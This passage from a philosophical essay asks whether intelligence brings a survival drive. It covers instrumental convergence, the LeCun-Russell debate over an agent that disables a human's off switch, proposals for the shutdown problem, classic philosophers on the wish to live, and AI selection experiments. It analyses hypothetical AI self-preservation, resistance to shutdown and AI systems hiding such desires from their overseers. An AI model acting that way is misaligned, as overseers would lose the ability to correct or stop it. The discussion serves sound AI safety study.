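chance of coffee if the robot continues − chance of coffee if it stops = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

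Continuing is therefore worth 0.8 of the goal to the robot. But this value depends on what would happen after it stopped, as some further invented figures show:

| What happens if the robot stops | Chance of coffee if it continues | Chance of coffee if it stops | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaces it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| A clumsier robot takes over | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| An equally good robot takes over | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
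| A better robot takes over | 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

A robot has no reason to resist being stopped if an equally good robot is ready to take over from it, and it has a reason to stop itself if a better one is ready. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a similar case, in which a weaker AI destroys itself so that a stronger one with the same goals can take charge.

The successor has to share the goal. A replacement that fetched only tea would leave the chance of coffee at 0.1, however well it worked. Bostrom concludes that preserving its goals can matter more to an artificial agent than preserving itself. Software can move to another computer or make exact copies of itself, so it may have little use for any particular body as long as something with the same goal carries on.

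LeCun has pointed out that the value of continuing should also fall to nothing once the coffee is on the table. Bostrom has an answer to this in his example of a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again, and then check its counting. Similarly, a robot that was 99 per cent sure it had delivered the coffee could raise its chance of success by up to one percentage point by staying on to check. That is a very weak reason to survive, but a machine with no other goals would act on it if staying on had no downside. LeCun's point holds only if the robot has something to lose by staying on, such as its owner's approval, or if its goal includes a point at which it should stop checking.

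### How a derived motive differs from fear

A mouse runs from a dark disc expanding overhead even if her sister could raise her young as well as she could. Over many generations, selection may have matched the strength of her fear to how much mothers usually matter to their young, but her fear does not weaken when her sister moves into the nest. The robot's motive to preserve itself, by contrast, would disappear as soon as it learned that an equally good replacement was on its way.

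The two motives also respond to different things. Fear responds to signs of dangers that killed the animal's ancestors or that the animal has learned about. A derived motive responds to anything the agent understands to be a threat to its goal, including things no animal has ever had to fear, such as a diary entry about its owner's plan to buy a new robot. But the agent must understand the threat to respond to it. Laboratory mice that have never met a hawk still run from the disc, while a robot that had never heard of hawks, and had no built-in alarm, would ignore it.

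Motives derived from other goals can be very weak or very strong. In an agent that simply maximises its chance of reaching a goal, a necessary means matters as much as the goal does. A robot that cares only about getting coffee, and must survive to get it, will give up anything else to survive. LeCun thinks derived motives are weaker than hardwired goals, because otherwise orangutans would try to dominate each other. But orangutans live largely alone, as he and Zador point out in Scientific American, so dominance would be of little use to most of them. Their lack of interest in it might therefore show that they have no instrumental reason to seek it, not that instrumental reasons are weak.

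LeCun's claim fits people better. Someone who knows she needs a medical check-up may put it off for years, but she would jump out of the way of a car at once. Fear works without her thinking about how much she values her life, and it is hard to switch off. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge that we may or may not manage to resist. He points out that most people have an instrumental reason to fill out their tax returns, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it.

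A robot's plan to stay on is a survival drive in a broad sense, but it is not an affect, because having the plan need not be good or bad for the robot. People probably have both kinds of motive. A woman may be afraid of heights and also want to live long enough to see her daughter grow up. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that desires like the one about her daughter give people a reason to go on living.

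A derived motive is easier to overcome than fear, but only in particular ways. A frightened animal may calm down when the danger has passed, or ignore its fear because it is starving. The robot no longer protects itself when it would lose nothing by shutting down, or when shutting down serves something it values more. Pleading with it would work only if the plea changed what it expected to happen to the coffee, or if it also cared about the person pleading.

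### The exchange of 2019

Most of these points came up when LeCun shared the article on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the discussion, which began when a reader suggested that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down.

Russell answered with a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions that move it between states and earn it rewards. His agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell pointed out that the best plan for getting coffee must include pressing the button, although nobody gave the agent hatred, emotions or a survival instinct.

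Suppose that the human switches the agent off one time in a thousand, and that the agent never fails otherwise. The agent gets the coffee with probability 0.999 if it leaves the button alone, and with probability 1 if it presses it. Since the model has no penalty for pressing, a gain of 0.001 is enough to make pressing the better choice.

Zador objected that attacking people is dangerous in real life because they hit back, or build other robots to protect themselves. In the example, if pressing the button led people to destroy the agent even once in a hundred attempts, its chance of getting the coffee would fall to 0.99, and it would do better to leave the button alone. Russell replied that pressing the button was the best plan in the particular model he had described. He compared Zador's objection to denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3.

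Russell had shown that an agent can have a reason to preserve itself without any emotion. Zador was right that Russell had not shown that a real agent would have a good enough reason to kill anyone, but this objection concerned killing, not self-preservation. Zador himself suggested that an all-powerful robot could instead put a force field round its off switch. That robot would not have to kill anyone, but it would still be preserving itself, and Russell noted that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he and others want to avoid.

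LeCun replied that the robot's instinct for self-preservation would vanish once it had delivered the coffee. He said that only very foolish people would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that engineers could add new safeguards later. He also argued that even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, and that a second machine built specially to stop it would win. He compared Russell's worry to pointing out that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true but no reason to expect engineers to leave out the brakes.

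The comparison concedes a good deal, because a car needs brakes only since it would otherwise keep rolling, and a robot needs a safeguard against self-preservation only if its goal would otherwise give it a reason to protect itself. LeCun's last four replies are about how people could prevent or contain this behaviour, and they don't address Russell's argument about its source. They do support the weaker claim that an intelligent machine need not protect itself, since engineers might succeed in giving it goals that include the safeguard.

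Much of the rest of the exchange was about how reliably engineers could do this. LeCun said that Facebook had corrected a bad goal years earlier, when it stopped maximising clicks. Russell saw the same episode as proof that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong goal. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, said the dispute was about whether people could make machines' goals match human values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell would not accept even the remaining 0.1 per cent risk to humanity's existence.

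In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, TurnTrout later complained that nobody in the exchange had asked the right question, which is how likely it is that seeking power would serve an agent's goals, given the world as it is and what we believe about its likely goals. The same question applies to survival. Russell's model shows that one goal leads to self-preservation in a small, simulated world, but we would like to know how many goals do so in the real world.

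### Goals that end when the machine stops

The argument depends on at least three conditions. The agent's goal must extend beyond its current action, or existing later would not help the agent achieve it. The goal must not apply only while the agent is running. The agent must also be able to foresee that someone might stop it and that being stopped would affect the goal.

Boudry, in an essay on the website Human Progress, argues that machines need not meet these conditions. In his view, Omohundro and Bostrom rely on an ambiguity in the word "goal". Evolved creatures have goals that they carry from one situation to the next, and nearly all of these goals require staying alive. A chess program's goal is confined to one game, or even one move. It can't deliver checkmate if somebody unplugs it, but no chess program resists being unplugged when it is about to win. Boudry says engineers should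 give every machine a goal to pursue "only while you are running" and subject to further instructions. They could add a rule that resisting shutdown reduces the machine's reward to zero.

The chess program does not resist being switched off, because its model of the world contains only a board and pieces, so it cannot foresee that someone might do so. This shows that an agent without such foresight will not protect itself, however well it plays. But we learn little from it about Russell's coffee agent, whose model includes a human and an off switch.

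Boudry's conditional goal is more promising, but it is easier to state in English than to turn into preferences. Suppose the coffee robot scores 1 for delivering coffee and has a 0.9 chance of doing so. Its designers must decide what score it gets if someone switches it off first. If that score is 0, the robot loses 0.9 on average when switched off, so it has a reason to resist. If the score is 1, it gains 0.1 on average, so it has a reason to switch itself off or provoke its owner into doing so. Only a score of 0.9 leaves it indifferent. If somebody then blocks the corridor and the robot's chance of success drops to 0.5, the score for being switched off must also drop to 0.5 to keep it indifferent.

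The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more general version of this result, which Thorstad describes. Given six assumptions about how an agent forms its preferences, it will reliably prevent its off switch from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it will press the switch itself. The theorem doesn't show that agents will tend to prefer survival to shutdown, but it does suggest that an agent with definite preferences will rarely be neutral between them.

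Designers could try to avoid the problem by making the robot ignore the possibility of shutdown when it compares plans. It would then have no reason to guard its off switch, but it would also have no reason to turn off the stove in case someone shut it down on its way to the kitchen door. Thorstad argues that the technical solutions researchers have proposed make systems perform considerably worse.

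Under the rule against resistance, a robot that is sure to lose its whole reward by resisting does better to accept shutdown and the remaining 0.1 chance of coffee. This rule has a different weakness, which is that the designers have to say what counts as resisting. Blocking the off switch obviously counts, but the robot could also avoid shutdown by making itself so useful that nobody would think of switching it off, and that probably doesn't count.

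Thorstad suggests a simpler way an agent might want to continue and still stop when asked. His dog would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement than leave it there, but when Thorstad tells him to drop it, he would rather drop it than disobey. The coffee robot could have similar preferences. If it valued continuing at 0.8 and respecting its owner's request at 2, it would fetch coffee until she told it to stop. Her request would also give it information. She might have noticed that the cup was cracked, which would give the robot another reason to stop if it cared about not scalding her.

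Thornley's proof excludes the first of these possibilities because it assumes that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with its off switch, not about whether it has interfered. Thorstad is right that an agent that respected people's wishes would care about the interference itself, but Thornley thinks that respect would be hard to train. Working out what follows from having a goal does not settle whether engineers can build an agent that has it.

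So Boudry is right that self-preservation is not inevitable, and that imagining machines as creatures like ourselves makes it seem inevitable. But he goes too far in treating the whole argument as a projection of evolved motives, because the coffee calculation uses only a goal, some probabilities and a subtraction.

### Random goals and abandoned goals

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow considers whether we should expect an agent to protect itself if we know nothing about its goals. Gallow imagines an agent whose desires are chosen at random, so that we have no more reason to expect it to like one possible future than another. If it has only two options, such as carrying on and stopping, each is equally likely to suit its desires better, because for every set of desires that favours carrying on, there is an equally probable set that favours stopping.

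In other decisions, Gallow found that such an agent is biased towards options that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later. He found no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, which include self-preservation. The bias towards having more choices later may still favour survival indirectly, because an agent that no longer exists has no choices. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that an agent can want to keep its options open without wanting it nearly enough to cause a catastrophe.

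*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that the argument does not need any such bias. If a goal takes time and requires the agent to keep running, then shutting the agent down early makes success less likely by definition. This is correct for an agent that already has such a goal, as a machine would if people had given it a long task. But it doesn't answer Gallow's question, which is what to expect of an agent whose goals could be anything, including a preference for being off.

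Another way of counting possible goals makes self-preservation look more likely. Thorstad describes a model by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to acquire any goal that would have led it to behave perfectly during training. In a new situation, the agent can shut down or carry on. A goal that favours shutting down can be changed by swapping the value it gives to being off with the value it gives to a state the agent could keep returning to. The new goal is equally likely, and it favours carrying on if the agent is patient enough. If there are ten such states, there are ten goals of this kind for each one that favours shutting down.

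The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they count the options differently. If carrying on is a single option, a randomly chosen goal is as likely to favor it as to favor stopping. If carrying on covers ten different things the agent might do next, stopping is one option among eleven and will seldom be the best. But Thorstad gives a good reason to doubt that all possible goals are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if she has never had the chance. If training shapes goals in a similar way, we can learn little about a trained system's goals by counting all the logically possible ones.

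The argument assumes that survival "promotes" an agent's goals. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that existing accounts of promotion do not support the alarming version of the conclusion. The coffee calculation uses one of these accounts, in which an action promotes a goal by making it more likely to be achieved. This gives the robot some reason to continue operating, but does not show that the reason outweighs all others.

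Another criticism is that an agent may not have to keep its goal. If the robot could stop wanting coffee, it would no longer need to survive to fetch it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that giving up a goal is never a failure to take the means to one's ends. A critic in the online discussion of the paper adapts one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal before the second. She paints all day but does not press the button. On the second day she leaves the wall half finished, but she no longer wants it blue, so she isn't neglecting any goal she has. According to Southan and his colleagues, she is not irrational at any time.

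The critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and can see that there won't be one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* discusses a theory that requires only that people's ends, beliefs and chosen means be consistent. On that theory, Marian could resolve the inconsistency by dropping her goal. But the same article notes that the different ways of restoring consistency don't seem equally rational.

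The critic's reply seems right if Marian wants the wall to be blue. It would fail if she wanted only to avoid neglecting whatever goal she had, because then dropping the goal would be as good as finishing the wall. Russell's robot is like the Marian who wants a blue wall. It evaluates outcomes by whether there will be coffee, and it can predict that there will be less coffee if it drops that goal.

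Southan accepted in the discussion that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it. He also explained that the paper describes what instrumental rationality forbids and does not predict what agents will do. His argument therefore does little to weaken the prediction that agents with goals will preserve themselves. It does show that the prediction requires the agent to care now about what happens later, as well as to be consistent.

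### What follows from intelligence

Bostrom's claim that a wide range of goals would give a machine a reason to preserve itself is more defensible than Russell's. Russell told a magazine that "any goal whatsoever" would do so, which is too strong. A machine whose goal is to be off by midnight has a reason to shut down, and so does one whose replacement is ready and would achieve its goal better.

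If the orthogonality thesis is true, self-preservation does not follow from intelligence alone, because the most intelligent machine possible could have a final goal that its own survival does nothing to promote, or no goal at all. In either case, its intelligence would help it see that surviving served no goal it had.

They may mean instead that self-preservation follows from intelligence together with certain goals, which is much more plausible. If an agent wants something that will take time, has good reason to think that nobody else will do it as well, and understands that someone might stop it, then it has a reason to stay in existence. It will act on this reason unless it has a stronger one not to. The agent needs intelligence to understand its situation, but survival is worth having only because of the goal. In the same way, a man who wants to be in Paris by noon, and knows that the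 only train leaves at eight, has a reason to get up early. He needs some intelligence to work this out, but we wouldn't say that getting up early is a consequence of intelligence.

On this second reading, an intelligence that did not evolve need not have a survival drive, but it may still have one. People build machines to do tasks, many of which take a long time. An engineer who gives a capable machine such a task may unintentionally give it a reason to protect itself, and would have to choose its other goals carefully to make sure that it stopped when asked.

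## Whether reason alone would tell a being to go on living

Intelligence might also lead to self-preservation more directly, without survival serving some other goal. A clever enough being might see that its own death would be bad, whatever else it wanted, much as it can see that 17 is a prime number. Intelligence would then supply a final goal, and the premise that intelligence is only a means would be false.

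### Hume on the love of life

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason by itself never moves anyone to act. People use reason to work out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or to learn from experience what causes what. But a merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and buy things, and knowing that a mushroom is deadly would not affect someone who didn't care about mushrooms or death.

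Hume also argued that a desire can't be true or false. The belief that there is a bridge over the river is false if there is no bridge, but thirst can't be false because it doesn't represent anything. A desire can therefore be unreasonable in only two cases, when it rests on a false belief or when the person chooses a means that won't work. Hume concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, or to prefer what one knows is worse for oneself. By the same argument, a being would not be making a mistake if it knew everything about its own death and did not mind dying.

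Hume listed "the love of life" among the instincts implanted in human nature, together with benevolence, resentment and kindness to children. He thought that these desires are often calm, and that people mistake them for reasoning because reasoning is calm too. A woman who changes the battery in her smoke alarm feels very little and may think she is only being sensible. If the house later fills with smoke, she feels what Hume called a violent passion. In his view, a desire moves her both times, and she uses reason only to work out what to do about batteries and exits. More than a century before Darwin, Hume held that the survival drive is an affect and that reason serves such states without producing them.

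Hume's account also suggests how a general wish not to die could arise if natural selection gave animals only separate defences. He observed that an aversion spreads from its first object to whatever we learn by reasoning is its cause or effect. A child who hates pain comes to dislike the dentist's chair. In the same way, someone who understands that death would end everything she enjoys may come to dislike death from any cause. She would have acquired this new aversion by reasoning, but she would have needed other likes and dislikes to start with.

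Some of Hume's argument is too simple. He says that passions give way as soon as we see that they rest on a mistake, yet later in the same book he describes people trembling at the edge of a precipice although they know they are perfectly safe. More seriously, he assumes that only a desire can move someone to act, and he does little to prove it. Philosophers who think that judging something to be good can be enough to move a rational person will reject that assumption. The man who knew he was drowning in his pool but did not feel like kicking seems to support Hume, but his brain tumours may explain why he did nothing, so we can't infer from his case whether the same knowledge would move a healthy person who had no love of life.

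### Kant on the duty to live

Immanuel Kant thought that reason could move people by itself. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he distinguishes two motives for staying alive. Nearly everyone has an immediate inclination to live, and Kant thinks the anxious care people take of their lives because of it has no moral worth. But he also holds that preserving one's life is a duty. To separate the two motives, he imagines a man who has lost all taste for life through misfortune and grief. The man wishes for death but preserves his life because he believes he ought to. Since he does this without any inclination to live, Kant concludes that duty moves him.

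If there are such people, they protect themselves without the usual survival drive. Habib's professor, who ate only "by principle", is nearly an example. But he had acquired his principles over a lifetime of wanting things, so his case can't show that reason alone would have produced them.

Kant partly agrees with Hume about the inclination to live. He argues that if nature had wanted a rational creature only to survive and be happy, it would have done better to leave both to instinct, which is more reliable than reason. He also says that understanding, wit and judgment can become extremely harmful if the will that uses them is not good. So for Kant, too, cleverness does not give a person goals. He thinks reason requires us to live, but he means a different ability from the one LeCun and Zador call intelligence. It is the ability to test the principle behind an action by asking whether everyone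 could act on it.

Kant imagines someone who is weary of life and considers ending it, on the principle that self-love permits this when life promises more suffering than pleasure. He asks whether this principle could be a law of nature and answers that it could not. In his view, self-love exists to further life, so a nature in which the same feeling also destroyed life would contradict itself.

Kant's argument is weak because a feeling can lead a being to preserve its life in most circumstances and to end it in others without any contradiction. Salmon, for example, protect themselves until they spawn. Kant has to assume that the only purpose of self-love is to prolong life, and evolutionary biology does not support that assumption.

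Kant has a better argument, which is that rational beings are ends in themselves. He says that food has value only because people get hungry, but a rational being's worth does not depend on anyone's wanting anything. The translator of one English edition points out that Kant relied on this idea in his later *Metaphysics of Morals*, where he calls suicide a debasement of the humanity in one's own person. The translator adds that the test of universal laws can rule out particular principles but can't by itself establish a duty to stay alive.

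Kant holds that moral laws bind every rational being, not only humans, so this argument would apply to a being that had never evolved. It is the clearest case of a philosopher deriving a reason to live from reason alone. But even if it succeeds, it does not establish a survival drive. On this argument, a rational being must not treat itself as a mere tool for avoiding misery, but it need not live as long as possible. The argument also applies only to a being that can act on principles it has tested for itself. A machine that was only very good at prediction and planning would presumably not qualify, so on Kant's view, too, a being could be highly intelligent in that sense and have no reason of its own to continue existing.

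Kant thinks that even acting from duty involves a feeling, respect for the moral law. In his view, reason itself produces this feeling, which differs from both inclination and fear. If he is right, a being's self-preservation might involve a feeling that natural selection never gave it.

### What death takes away

Leaving morality aside, a being might also conclude that death would be bad for it. The Greek philosopher Epicurus disagreed. He argued that everything good or bad lies in sensation and that the dead have none, so death is nothing to the person who dies. On this view, a clever being that thought hard about death would find no reason to fear it or to seek it.

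The best-known modern reply comes from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argues in *Death* (1970) that dying is bad only "because of the desirability of what it removes". He points out that people who do not want to die are usually willing to be unconscious, as long as it does not take much out of their waking lives. A patient who calmly accepts an anaesthetic may still dread dying in the operation. She minds losing the years afterwards, and a loss can be bad for someone who never experiences it. According to Oxford University Press's chapter summary of the essay, Nagel thinks it unreasonable to limit a person's misfortunes to what she experiences at a given time. A man whose friends ridicule him behind his back, for example, is unfortunate even if he never finds out.

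Nagel's reply to Epicurus is persuasive, but it makes the badness of death depend on what is good about being alive. Against Professional Philosophy's *Nagel On the Nature of Our Own Death* (2020) identifies these goods as certain states, conditions and types of activity. Death takes away more of them in some cases than in others, so *On the Deprivation Account of the Evil of Death* argues that some deaths are a lesser evil than others. A being whose life contained none of these goods would lose nothing by dying. A machine that answered every question correctly but enjoyed nothing, suffered nothing and wanted nothing could understand Nagel's essay and correctly conclude that the essay gave it no reason to protect itself.

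Bernard Williams bases the reason to live on what a person wants. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), he distinguishes desires that are conditional on being alive from those that are not. A woman who expects to be alive tomorrow wants lunch tomorrow, but she would not think of lunch as a reason to stay alive. If she is building a boat and wants to finish it, she does not want this only on the condition that she is alive, so she has a reason to live long enough to finish it. Williams calls such desires categorical. The goal that Boudry would give machines, to do something "only while you are running", is a conditional desire.

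Williams takes his title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, a singer who has taken an elixir of life. She has lived for 342 years, about 300 of them at the age of 42. Everything bores her, and she refuses to take the elixir again. Williams argues that anyone who lived long enough would eventually run out of categorical desires, though many philosophers dispute this. Even if he is wrong, Elina's intelligence does not give her anything to live for, although she has had three centuries to learn things and nothing suggests that her mind is failing. Because she is fictional, her case shows only that Williams's idea is coherent.

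For Nagel, a being needs something good to lose before it has a reason to go on living, and for Williams it needs something it wants. In both cases, the being uses reason to work out how death would affect things that already matter. Nagel's account depends less on desire, because an early death could be bad for a depressed man who currently wants nothing. But death could be bad for him without his being moved to avoid it. He might agree that he would enjoy life again in a year and still not care about that future enjoyment. If thinking about it can make him care, perhaps because he remembers what enjoyment was like, he is drawing on a past in which he cared about things, which the machine that only answers questions doesn't have.

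Derek Parfit and others believe that some reasons for acting do not depend on anyone's desires, and that a fully rational being would respond to them. If they are right, a fully rational being that recognized that death was bad would try to avoid it. But an intelligent being with nothing good in its future would still lack this reason to live, because it would lose nothing good by dying.

### Metzinger's existence bias

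The philosopher Thomas Metzinger suspects that a being more rational than humans would care less about staying alive. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, a 2017 essay on the website Edge, he imagines a superintelligence, a machine that knows far more than humanity and reasons better in every field, including ethics. It is benevolent, respects the values people gave it, and understands the biases that evolution built into human thinking. Metzinger offers the scenario as a tool for thinking and assigns no probability to it.

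Metzinger claims that our deepest bias is "existence bias", a tendency to do almost anything to prolong our own existence. In his view, survival is our default goal whenever we are uncertain, even if pursuing it violates the rules of rational choice, because evolution has built this goal into our nervous systems. He connects the bias with what the Buddha called *bhava-tanhā*, the craving for existence, and with Friston's idea that living things act to confirm the prediction that they will go on existing. In the German version, *Die mitfühlende Superintelligenz, die Böses schafft* (2017), he calls it *Überlebenstrieb* ("survival drive").

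Metzinger thinks that a fully rational superintelligence would lack this default. It would "never have any problem with ending its own existence" if it saw good reasons to do so or no positive reasons to continue. He uses the scenario mainly to argue that such a machine might judge that suffering outweighs happiness in most lives and conclude that people should stop having children.

A perfectly rational machine would almost certainly shut itself down if it had good reasons to do so and none to continue. The coffee robot would do the same if a better robot were ready to take over. This is compatible with Bostrom's argument for self-preservation, because a machine in the middle of a long task has a reason to continue.

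A mind with no bias towards existence is indifferent to existing until it wants something. It has no reason to continue, but it has no reason to stop either, since switching itself off is an action that also needs a reason. Suppose that a machine values another hour of running at 0 and an hour of being off at 0. It would neither resist being switched off nor switch itself off. If it also valued saving electricity at 0.01 an hour, it would turn itself off. If it put that value on learning something new each hour instead, it would keep running. In either case, something it wanted would decide the matter, as Hume would have expected.

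Existence bias is overstated as a description of people. Kolbe volunteered to die in another man's place, and people regularly risk their lives for excitement or by smoking. Metzinger writes "almost anything", so he could treat these as exceptions. But a single craving for endless life does not fit the separate defences that natural selection seems to have built. If people do wish for endless life, they may have reached that wish partly by thinking, along the lines Hume suggested.

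### An error or a basic value

Calling something a bias implies that it departs from a standard. A bathroom scale that shows 72 kilograms for a 70-kilogram person is biased because its reading differs from the person's true weight. It is much less clear what the correct strength of a wish to live would be.

Some attitudes to danger are mistaken by Hume's two tests. A visitor who trembles on a glass floor she knows will hold her has a fear that does not match her beliefs. A man who drives a thousand kilometres because he is afraid of dying in a plane crash has chosen a means that makes his death more likely. We can call both of these errors without deciding how much anyone ought to want to live. Correcting them would not change how much the visitor and the man want to stay alive. Metzinger criticizes the goal of survival itself rather than how people pursue it.

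He cannot say that the goal conflicts with objective truths about value, because he does not believe there are any. In the same essay he writes that "normative sentences have no truth-values". His superintelligence instead takes people's own deep intuitions, such as that pleasure is good and pain is bad, and tries to make them consistent and to work out what is in people's best interest. The standard must therefore come from other things that people value. But most people also value being alive. If this conflicts with their wish to avoid suffering, consistency requires one of the two to give way but does not determine which.

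Coming from evolution doesn't make the wish to live a bias, either. Our aversion to pain also evolved, and Metzinger treats it as something the machine should respect. If an evolutionary origin were enough to turn a preference into a bias, the machine would have no standard left for judging any preference.

Lukas Gloor raised a closely related objection in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* (2017), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to reduce suffering. He argues that the machine's conclusion depends on how its designers define the task. If they program it to infer people's values from their choices, it would count continued life among those values, because people nearly always choose to go on living, and it could never find that they were biased. If they program it to work out what people would want if they were better informed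 and more consistent, it could classify the wish to live as an error. But there are many ways to resolve the conflicts within one person's mind, and the designers would have to choose between them. Gloor asks the reader whether a preference for continued existence over avoiding suffering is a possible bias or an axiom that we are not willing to question.

Gloor thinks Metzinger's concept of existence bias has "substantial merit" and that there are many reasons to give suffering more weight than happiness. But he objects that an account based only on how experiences feel leaves out people's life goals. Suppose a novelist expects her last two years to be mostly unpleasant but wants to live them anyway to finish a book. If the machine counts only pleasure and suffering, it will classify this wish as a bias. By Williams's account, she has an excellent reason to live, and the machine's calculations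 would probably not change her mind.

Someone who thinks only experience matters can still disagree with Metzinger. Nagel holds that experience itself has positive weight, in addition to the weight of its pleasant and unpleasant contents. BestRef's *Thomas Nagel (English Wikipedia)* quotes the passage from the 1979 version of his essay. On this view, a life can be worth living even when the bad in it outweighs the good. Nagel may be wrong, but someone who values experience this way has not overlooked any fact that a superintelligence could point out.

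Metzinger could still be right that wanting to live is an error for some people. Someone may firmly believe, after long thought, that a certain kind of existence is not worth prolonging, yet repeatedly go against that judgment out of fear. Her fear then conflicts with her other values, but another person could have the same fear and endorse it. Whether wanting to live is an error therefore depends on what else the person values, and for most people the wish to live is among the values they would use to judge the rest.

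If wanting to live is a basic value, reason neither produces it nor counts against it. An unevolved being could have this value, just as it could have almost any other final goal under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. But it could not reason its way to this value unless Kant is right that reason alone gives us a duty to preserve our lives. Otherwise, the value would have to come from its makers, whatever it learned from, or other things it already cared about.

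## What artificial systems show

No language model descends from animals that had to escape predators, but the best ones can solve problems that few people could do in their heads, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 calculations like this and no tool except one for submitting answers. By the end of one version of the experiment, 94 per cent of its answers were right.

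In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four other models work out a company's yearly results from its files. In profitable years, all four reported the results correctly every time. Unlike a pocket calculator, which is better at arithmetic but can't do anything else, such models can reach goals in a fairly wide range of situations, whether or not they understand what they are doing.

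AI models that never protected themselves would be good examples of intelligence without a survival drive. But if models sometimes do protect themselves, this doesn't show that intelligence produces the drive, because the behaviour could have other sources. Selection among AI systems might favour it, or a model might protect itself because it has a goal that requires it to keep running, or because it imitates the people whose writing it learned from.

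### Selection among AI systems

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems already meet the conditions for natural selection. They differ from one another, new ones inherit features from earlier ones, and the ones that compete best get copied and developed further. He expects companies and governments to hand over more and more decisions to whichever systems help them beat their rivals. He also expects those systems to deceive people and seek power, because natural selection usually favours selfishness. If he is right, LeCun and Zador's argument fails because it assumes that AI systems do not evolve.

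In the philosophical paper *The Selfish Machine*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that dogs also meet these conditions. Dogs vary, inherit their traits and differ in how many puppies they have, yet most breeds are gentle because breeders don't let aggressive dogs reproduce. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this definition AI systems are domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making altered copies of itself. They add that domesticated AI systems can still be unsafe, because an army could breed them to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they ever "go feral" and copy themselves without supervision.

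Competition between companies need not change this. In the essay *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry points out that airlines compete fiercely and flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash. The comparison is reassuring only where customers can see the fault, and they may not notice when an AI assistant has begun to act to keep itself running.

The reply therefore depends on how well people can recognise what they are selecting. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which people restore or support the AI systems whose behaviour they like. If they direct this help too inaccurately, selection does not favour behaviour that benefits humans. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selfishness is less of a concern, because people select AI for usefulness and so get systems that flatter and submit. Human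 control could also weaken over time. According to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), AI systems increasingly help to design their successors, although people will at first decide which of them get computing power.

The experiment with the calculations shows how selection can produce something nobody asked for. Pilgrim and colleagues ran 20 agents at a time on the same model, differing only in their written instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new one, whose instructions were copied from one of the five most profitable agents and then altered.

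After 25 rounds, accuracy in the first market had risen from 37 to 94 per cent. In the second it had fallen from 37 to 10 per cent, although no rule rewarded mistakes. An agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer, the average at the start, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt after five rounds. One that wrote 160, the average at the end, would last 17 rounds. The agents that wrote least lasted longest, and they calculated badly because these models do arithmetic by writing out the steps. In a third version the program removed agents at random, and accuracy did not fall, so the copying alone does not explain the drop in the second market.

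A survival drive could in principle spread in the same way, if it came with something customers wanted, such as persistence in long tasks. The experiment did not test this. Nobody told the agents that they could go bankrupt, and they had no memory between rounds. The successful agents stayed in business without an inner drive to do so.

Boudry notes that thousands of years of breeding have not removed the survival drive from cattle, which still kick and struggle when distressed. Cattle inherited this drive from wild ancestors, which AI systems don't have, though AI systems do learn from text written by people who have such ancestors.

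### Learning fear from books

A language model first learns to predict the next word in human writing. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) explains why this could teach it something about emotion. A desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one, so a model that tracks characters' feelings will predict the text better. Developers then train the model to write the part of a helpful assistant. They can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people.

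A model could learn in this way how people act when they fear for their lives. It would then behave as if it had an evolved emotion, even though it had not evolved and had not worked out that it needs to survive. LeCun and Zador's argument leaves out this possibility.

Imitation also weakens one of Boudry and Friederich's replies. Critics may object that a clever AI that wanted to survive would hide that desire from the people selecting it. They answer that this objection is circular, because it assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. But the objection isn't circular if an AI can start out with some selfishness learned by imitating human writing.

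### Agents that run out of energy

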